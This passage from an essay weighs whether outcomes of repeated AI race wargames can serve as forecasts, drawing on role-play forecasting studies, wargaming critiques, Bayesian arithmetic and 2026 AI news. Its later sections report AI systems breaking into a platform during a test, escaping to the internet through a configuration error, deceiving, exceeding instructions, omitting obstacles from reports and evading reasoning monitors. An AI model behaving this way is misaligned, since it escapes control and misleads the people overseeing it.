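| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
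| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-plays did best in every conflict, which few people would have predicted. Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists, 40 per cent for role-plays by novices and 30 per cent for novices' unaided judgement.

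Between 10 and 22 groups role-played each conflict, about as many as there are games in a small series of AI games. The groups' most common outcome matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three.

These results also allow a rough check on whether frequencies can be used as probabilities. If they can, an outcome that occurs in 60 per cent of role-plays should be the real one about 60 per cent of the time. On average, the most common outcome occurred in about 65 per cent of a conflict's role-plays, so it should have been right in about five of the eight conflicts. It was right in seven, which would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time if the frequencies were accurate probabilities. The frequencies therefore worked at least tolerably well as probabilities, although eight conflicts is a small sample.

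The comparison with game theorists is the weakest part of the study. Green e-mailed 558 of them for the first study, and 21 sent back at least one completed questionnaire. He found no sign that they had built formal models, so he tested their judgement rather than game theory. Role-playing also did better in comparisons with other methods, which matter more here. According to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who didn't use a formal method were right about one time in three. People who used structured analogies, predicting from how similar past conflicts ended, were right 45 per cent of the time. But in 2005, Green knew of no studies comparing the methods except his own and Armstrong's, so the evidence came from two researchers who both thought well of role-playing.

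### How far does this carry over to AI games?

Green found that the players' backgrounds hardly mattered, which is encouraging for games in which students play presidents. In some of the steel company role-plays, he gave the chairman's role to a "natural leader" and the financial roles to people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups in which he assigned roles at random. In the nurses' dispute, two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators argued for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement, while most of the student groups finished within an hour.

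But the students were playing roles they could easily imagine. Most people have argued about money or with a manager, and have seen strikes in the news, but nobody has decided whether to deploy RTAI. Although the dispute between Iraq and Syria was further from the students' experience, nine of ten groups reached the real outcome, in which Syria released more water. But that conflict was also easier to predict without role-playing, since three-quarters of the game theorists got it right. The role-plays did worst on the artists' protest, which almost nobody else could predict either.

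The conflicts also had a different structure. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), which summarises Armstrong's evidence, concludes that role-playing predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. AI involves large changes, but Intelligence Rising has four teams, and the American company and government often want different things. The game is close to Armstrong's ideal if the companies act as part of their national blocs, but otherwise it has more possible coalitions than any of Green's conflicts.

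Green's participants also had only three to six options for each conflict. For all but two of the conflicts, the researchers listed the options after the real conflict had ended, which ensured that the right answer was included. Players in an AI race game can try nearly anything, and its designers have to list the possible endings without knowing the real one. If the real outcome is one nobody thought of, its frequency will be zero however many sessions they run.

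Even when the real decision is known, it can be hard to tell which option matches it. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, with a score of 10 for one that matched the real decision. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.25. In three conflicts, including the water dispute, most of them thought that no option matched completely.

The length of the story may be the biggest difference. Each of Green's groups made one decision, while a session of Intelligence Rising involves dozens, and later ones depend on earlier ones. If a story turned on five decisions and players matched the real choice 62 per cent of the time at each, they would match all five in about 9 per cent of sessions. That figure understates how often they would reach the real ending if different paths lead to it, as they might if several kinds of quarrel all end in a race. But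 it suggests that the frequency of an ending after seven turns deserves less trust than the frequency of a choice in the first turn.

Green's conflicts had also really happened, so P(S) was 1 in every case, and he could check the forecasts against the actual outcomes. The organisers of AI games can't assume that P(S) is 1 or check their results in this way.

Green's research therefore supports using AI games to study a single decision much better than it supports a claim that 70 per cent of races end in war. A researcher could take one decision out of the story, such as whether a US company accepts a partnership when the government threatens to nationalise it. The game would have two sides, a written description of the situation, and options such as accepting, bargaining for a veto over deployment, going to court or moving abroad. Twenty groups could play it in an hour each, and if fourteen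 accepted the partnership, Green's results would be a reason to take that frequency seriously.

### The case against counting

People have doubted conclusions drawn from such games for about as long as the games have existed. The blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in 1964, in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail. Levine thought the issues were still relevant 27 years later and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991).

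Levine objected that biases in the gaming process make it a poor way even to come up with hypotheses. He also thought that people would use the results as evidence when they had no value as evidence, and warned that readers would probably mistake any result that sounded like a confirmed policy conclusion for one.

Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, defended the games. In a 1961 passage that Green quotes, he had written that no straightforward analysis can solve such a problem, predict its outcome or map all the routes it could take, whereas a game does generate these complexities. This is a good argument for playing the games, but it doesn't support counting their outcomes to estimate likelihoods. A game that helps people discover routes they hadn't considered may not show which route is most likely.

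The blog post also explains why Cold War crises suited this kind of game. There were two main adversaries, and a control team could play all the other states. The stakes were high and time was short, so top leaders bypassed the normal policy process and made the decisions themselves. An AI race may last for years and involve companies, legislatures, courts and investors, so a game that includes only the leaders leaves out more of what determines the outcome.

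Other RAND researchers compared games with reality more directly. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, looked for common patterns in three gaming experiments and considered how the escalation of violence in games compares with that in real crises. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, revisited a planning game that RAND had played six times in 1962. The players had developed ten years of American and Soviet forces, which Brown and Paxson could compare with the forces the two countries actually built. The main causes they give for the differences include unforeseen changes in policy and technology. RAND had not meant the game as a forecast, and it involved no role-playing, so the results don't contradict Green. They do illustrate an error that repetition can't correct, because another hundred sessions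 in 1962 would have omitted the same technologies. An AI game's technology tree can likewise omit technologies that its designers don't foresee.

The most direct argument against counting outcomes comes from Robert Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes a military organisation that combined the findings of many games by giving more weight to results that occurred more often. He considered the system badly flawed in practice because it recorded senior experts' comments instead of what had happened in play. The same experts were invited to game after game, so anyone with a favourite theory could give it more weight by repeating it.

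Rubel also objects to counting in principle. Games differ in their aims and design, so similar events may not mean the same thing. He imagines a type of ship that sinks in two games, one that tested the ship's defences and another in which the umpires sank ships on purpose to see how commanders would handle the reports. Counting the losses together would make the ship look more vulnerable than the evidence warrants. He writes that players also tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality, because no lives are at stake, no subordinates object to dangerous orders, and players have nothing to plan for after the last move. He concludes that researchers can combine lessons from several games as long as they attach no significance to how many times something happened.

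In AI games, the objection about sinking ships is a problem for anyone who combines RAND's sessions with those of Intelligence Rising, but much less so within a series that uses almost the same rules. The objection that players have no tomorrow is serious, because the late attacks and the refusals to delay RTAI both happen just before play stops. Green's players had no tomorrow either, yet nine of ten groups settled the water dispute without a war. Role-play therefore doesn't make aggression inevitable, but his players were settling a dispute through a mediator, and no team could win by striking first.

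Rubel also distinguishes between rigidly and freely assessed games. In a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules determine the result of each move. If those rules represent reality well, it can make sense to work backwards from the outcome to the reasons for it. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide what happens, partly according to the time available and the aims of the session. Rubel thinks such a game can reveal defects in a plan but can't show who would win. Intelligence Rising has dice and scores, but its facilitators decide most policy actions by judgement, so its endings are closer to those of a freely assessed game.

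He does allow statistics in one case. Some wargames test how officers communicate and give orders. The battle is simulated, but the officers really do have to pass on information, so researchers can run a simple version many times and treat the results as experimental data. The same distinction could apply to AI games. Players really do bargain, hide information or fail to agree before a deadline, but a treaty collapses the Taiwanese economy only because a facilitator says it does. Frequencies of bargaining failures could therefore be evidence about how people bargain, while frequencies of economic collapse are evidence about the facilitator. This may also partly explain Green's success, since nearly everything that decided his conflicts was a negotiation his players could carry out themselves.

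### Possibilities, mechanisms and missing options

Most people who have thought about wargames take a position between treating them as forecasts and dismissing them. Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that at its best it indicates what is possible in a situation and how some causes might lead to some effects. Garry Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, thought that free-form games, in which teams respond to a scenario under a referee, were the hardest type to control technically but the most likely to produce new insights into complex problems.

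A single session can be enough to raise an important possibility. Rubel describes a wargame that the Japanese fleet staff played before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Somebody asked what would happen if American aircraft carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the attack on the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question because their plan relied on surprise. A researcher counting outcomes would have recorded the ambush as a single mention, even though it turned out to be the most important idea in the game.

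Repetition can help here too. In games at the Naval War College in the 1920s and 1930s, players repeatedly found that the US Navy would need bases on the Pacific islands between Hawaii and the Philippines. Rubel reports that the navy took many years to fully abandon the idea of sailing straight to the Philippines. The finding deserved attention because ships need fuel and repairs, and the distance was enormous. When the organisers can explain a recurring result by a mechanism that also exists outside the game, the explanation matters more than the number of repetitions.

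With this approach, organisers of AI games would describe the mechanism behind the runner-up's attacks on the leader instead of writing that they happened often. In this case, the mechanism is a government's fear of losing its independence once its rival deploys RTAI. Organisers would also list what the attackers knew, which alternatives they considered, and what might have changed their minds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do give the main reason for the attacks, which is one of the best things in their paper. A missing option would be one that no team had the means to try, such as a way for the leader to prove it wouldn't use RTAI against its rival.

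Not all organisers keep to this position consistently. RAND's Rich Girven does when he describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Gruetzemacher and colleagues are less consistent. They can legitimately use "usually" and "often" to describe what happened in sessions, but the facilitators also let the sessions increase their worry about a military conflict over AI, which treats a frequency in a game as evidence of real-world likelihood. Readers in government may well do the same. Levine's warning applies to them, because a sentence about what usually happens, followed by a recommendation, looks very much like a confirmed conclusion.

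Organisers can defend their advice without a forecast, because some precautions are worth taking even against unlikely events. A government buys fire engines without knowing where the next fire will be. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 units and a precaution would prevent it half the time. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it's worth taking whenever the probability of the disaster is above 2 per cent. If it costs 30 units, the probability has to be above 60 per cent.

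A game that merely shows how a rogue AI could lead two governments into a misunderstanding may be a good enough reason to set up the private channel to Beijing that RAND's players wanted. The organisers probably don't need to know how likely such a misunderstanding is. Nationalising AI companies would be expensive and hard to reverse, so before recommending it they probably would need some idea of how likely a dangerous race is without it. That would require inferring real-world likelihoods from the frequencies in their games.

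### How far should a race in the game change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to measure how much game results should change an estimate of a real-world likelihood. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that governments and companies are likely to race towards advanced AI. You then hear that teams raced in most sessions of a series of games.

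The result counts as evidence only to the extent that you would expect it more if racing were truly likely than if it weren't. Suppose the chance of a racing result is 0.9 in a world where racing is likely. In a world where it isn't, the chance might still be 0.7, because the rules reward speed, the players have read about AI races, and the session ends when someone gets there. The revised probability is:

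(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56%

The racing result moved your belief by only 6 percentage points. A series in which most teams didn't race would have lowered it from 50 to 25 per cent, because the chance of such a series is 0.1 if racing is likely and 0.3 if it isn't. When a game's setup makes racing easy, sessions without a race are more informative, so organisers should describe them in detail even if there are few.

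The important number is how often the game would produce races in a world where racing is unlikely. The table varies only this number and keeps the chance of a racing result at 0.9 for a world where racing is likely.

| Chance of a racing result if racing is not likely | Belief after a racing result | Belief after a series without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 13% |
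| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |

Treating every session as a separate piece of evidence can make the answer look stronger than it is. Suppose teams raced in 39 of 43 sessions, and the chance of a race in each session was 0.9 if racing is likely in the real world and 0.7 if it isn't. Multiplying the evidence from all the sessions would raise your belief that racing is likely from 50 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

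That calculation is wrong because it assumes that the game would produce races in exactly 70 per cent of sessions if real-world racing weren't likely, and nobody knows this. Perhaps the rules and players would produce races in 90 per cent of sessions whether or not racing is likely in the real world, in which case we would expect about 39 races in 43 sessions. As with biased players, running more sessions doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the game's rate relates to the world.

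A few games designed by people who disagree about AI would probably be better evidence than another hundred sessions of one game. Imagine that ten groups independently designed ten race games, each with a 0.9 chance of a racing result if the hypothesis is true and a 0.7 chance if it is false. Ten racing results in a row would then raise your belief in the hypothesis from 50 to about 93 per cent. Real designers aren't independent, since they tend to read the same papers and play one another's games, so their results would be weaker evidence than this.

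Green's method could be adapted to estimate the two chances instead of guessing them. Researchers could collect past rivalries over new technologies, some in which the competitors raced and some in which they held back. They would disguise each one, as Green did when he renamed Syria "Midistan", and have groups play them under the rules of an AI race game. If groups raced in nine out of ten rivalries that had been races and in seven out of ten that hadn't, the numbers in the example would be about right. If they raced in only two of the ten that hadn't, a racing result would be much stronger evidence, and would raise a belief of 50 per cent to 82 per cent.

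Disguising the historical cases would be difficult. Anyone would recognise the race to build the atomic bomb, even with the names changed, so the researchers would have to use obscure cases. They would also have to write the rules without making them fit the known outcomes. But the work would take a few dozen sessions, and the organisers of AI games have already shown they can run that many.

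## Do the recurring patterns match what has happened so far?

Organisers can compare the patterns that recurred in their sessions with what has happened since. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did a little of this for 2020 to 2024. Organisers could also run disguised historical rivalries through an AI race game, but nobody has done so yet.

### The designers look back

The designers of Intelligence Rising wanted their technology tree to follow the likely course of AI over the coming decades. They sped it up partly for teaching and partly because a shorter story let players work with familiar geopolitics. The faster pace proved closer to reality than their estimates.

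This is a limited success for the game. The players didn't set the pace, so its accuracy isn't evidence about how players behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't list when each technology arrived in the game and in the world, so others can't check how close the match was. Four years covers only two turns of a session that usually lasts five to seven, so the comparison doesn't reach the turns with the late attacks and hurried negotiations.

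The designers' biggest mistake was about the role of start-ups. The companies in the game are large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups appear only as outside shocks. The designers picked Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. In the early freeform games, they tried adding other teams and found that players without AI research capacity or the power to regulate it barely affected the outcome. That was a reasonable argument for having four teams, but it gave the designers no reason to expect that small companies would acquire research capacity.

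The omission matters more now because most of the events of 2026 that resemble the game involve OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released its latest flagship model while raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Depending on investors gives a company a reason to release quickly, and that reason is much weaker for Alphabet, which has its search business. A game without companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could understate the commercial pressure to race.

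### Companies race and put safety second

Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed all twelve patterns in a preprint published in October 2024, so they can't have adjusted the list to fit events in 2025 and 2026. One pattern is that technology companies generally race, and stress safety to governments while often giving it lower priority internally.

Some of OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this description. On 27 October, a month after cancelling the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, it released a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra reached "Critical", the higher of two cybersecurity levels in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2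 Astra with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding in its safety report that the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. In some tests it is also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

But OpenAI also slowed down several times. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In August, OpenAI set out new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Axios reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese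 news site IT之家. Anthropic delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

The companies lost something by making these pauses, but neither of OpenAI's pauses would show up in Intelligence Rising, where a turn lasts two years. A facilitator who resolved the same events would probably say the companies raced throughout.

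The race in the games is therefore a fair match for what has happened. The claim about safety is harder to judge, because the facilitators never defined how much money or delay would amount to putting safety first. Opinions from inside the companies don't settle the question. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that some employees fear executives will put profit ahead of safety. This is evidence of what employees believe about their managers, and the players who portrayed reckless companies may have believed the same.

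The match is also weak evidence that the game can predict events. When the preprint appeared, ChatGPT had been out for almost two years and rival companies were already releasing competing products. Almost anyone who followed the industry would have expected that competition to continue.

### Governments and companies take sides

In the sessions, governments teamed up with companies from their own country, and the ties became more formal towards the end. Some real events in the United States resemble this pattern. On 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that the heads of six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so someone coding the data would class it as informal cooperation rather than a partnership.

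In November, the US government tightened its rules on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news report reposted by Head Topics, says the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. If so, the government is restricting its rival while sparing its own firms, much as US teams do in the game.

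The real American bloc is less united, however. The same report describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some of Nvidia's chips. The government still licenses certain sales to China. In Intelligence Rising, two or three people usually play the whole US government and can settle such an argument in a few minutes, so the game probably makes governments look more coherent than they are.

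Informal cooperation between Washington and American companies matches the early and middle turns fairly well, but nothing like the late takeovers has happened in the United States yet. These events also provide almost no evidence about China, where the facilitators saw the closest blocs. Companies have to obey the laws of the country they are based in, so some alignment was likely regardless of the games' results.

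### Agreements come late and break

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks about advanced AI by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said the aims before the next summit included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The direct channel is close to what RAND's players asked for.

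Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

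In the game, "late" means shortly before somebody builds RTAI. Nobody knows when that will happen, so we can't yet tell whether this dialogue began late. It began in the last turn if RTAI arrives in 2027, but about nine turns early if RTAI arrives in 2045.

The fragility of agreements is just as hard to score. The facilitators' finding about defection concerns treaties to slow down or share RTAI, and the two governments have no such treaty. The understanding in Shenzhen may not count as an agreement, since there is no published text for a coder to compare with later actions. The new chip rules angered Beijing, but they broke no AI agreement.

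The only fair comparison is that such treaties were rare in the sessions and none had appeared in the real world by late November 2026. Most observers of US-China relations would have expected this too.

### Nobody holds back a system

The claim that no team delayed deploying RTAI over safety looks like the one that events have contradicted. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited in Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), explained that the model had done badly on tests of whether it behaves as intended. She said it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

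GPT-6.1 Astra probably wasn't RTAI, though. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term for AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. They place the generative AI of 2024 closer to a lower category, alongside electricity and the internal combustion engine. AI has improved a great deal since then. But OpenAI replaced the cancelled model with GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, and society has not since changed on the scale of the industrial revolution.

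OpenAI also gave up much less than a team in the game would have. It could keep selling its other models and might still release a better one within weeks. A team with RTAI in Intelligence Rising would have to pass up a possible win while its rivals were about to finish.

"Deploy" also means something different in the game than it does at AI companies. OpenAI describes three stages for its models: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A company can cancel a release and keep using the model itself. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* says an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In the game, deploying RTAI is a single decision followed by a safety roll, so withholding a product may not count as a delay in the game's sense.

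The closest match to the 2026 cancellation in the sessions is a team pausing before anyone reaches RTAI, which the facilitators did see. The cancellation therefore doesn't refute their claim. It does count against a looser version that some readers may have inferred, that AI companies never give up a release for safety.

A fairer comparison may come soon. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, though neither company has committed to one. If a company built a system that could do most of its own research, kept even its employees from using it for a year, and watched a rival release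 something similar, most people would accept that as the kind of delay that no team in the 43 sessions chose.

### What a track record would have to show

Comparisons made after the event are easy to bias, because the person making them chooses both the events and how to read the patterns. A convincing track record would need claims the organisers wrote down beforehand, a fixed rule for scoring them, and informed observers' expectations from the same date for comparison.

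The preprint partly meets the first requirement and none of the others. It predates the events, but a statement that something "often" happens has no deadline and is hard to prove wrong. To score the patterns, someone would have to turn them into claims with dates and probabilities. The table below gives examples of claims that could have been written in October 2024, with a deadline of late November 2026 and invented probabilities.

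| Claim | Based on the game | Informed observer | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI company releases a flagship model that does worse than its predecessor on one of the company's own safety tests | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| The United States and China sign a written agreement to limit AI development | 10% | 5% | No |
| A leading AI company cancels a flagship release over safety | 5% | 20% | Yes |

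The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Game: (0.1² + 0.1² + 0.95²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.31

Observer: (0.1² + 0.05² + 0.8²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.22

The game-based forecasts score worse than a forecast of 50% on every claim, almost entirely because of the third claim. If that claim had been about RTAI, it would still be unresolved, and the other two would give the game an excellent score of 0.01. Because one choice of wording can change the score this much, the wording has to be settled before scoring, and someone other than the designers should judge the results.

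The observer's column matters just as much, because a claim can only be used to test the value of playing the game if the game's forecast differs from the observer's. On the first claim, the two are identical. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that international relations experts would expect many of their twelve patterns but not others, and they don't say which. Sorting them would identify the claims most worth scoring.

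If the game's results contradicted the observers on ten unrelated claims and turned out to be correct on eight, luck would produce a result at least that good only about 5 per cent of the time. Finding ten disagreements might require checking several dozen claims. The claims would also have to be fairly independent, since one crisis over Taiwan could settle five of them at once.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for an AI strategy game. The designers' retrospective comes closest, but it does not include a list of claims made in advance or an outside judge. The method is well established. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could cite the 2022 forecasting tournament as evidence of underestimated progress only because its participants had given figures for particular dates.

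The AI Futures Project could start almost immediately, because its exercise opens in April 2027. Before then, the project could publish criteria for deciding whether the world has reached the exercise's starting position, ask a few outside experts how likely that is, and name a judge. This would test the designers' scenario rather than anything the players did.
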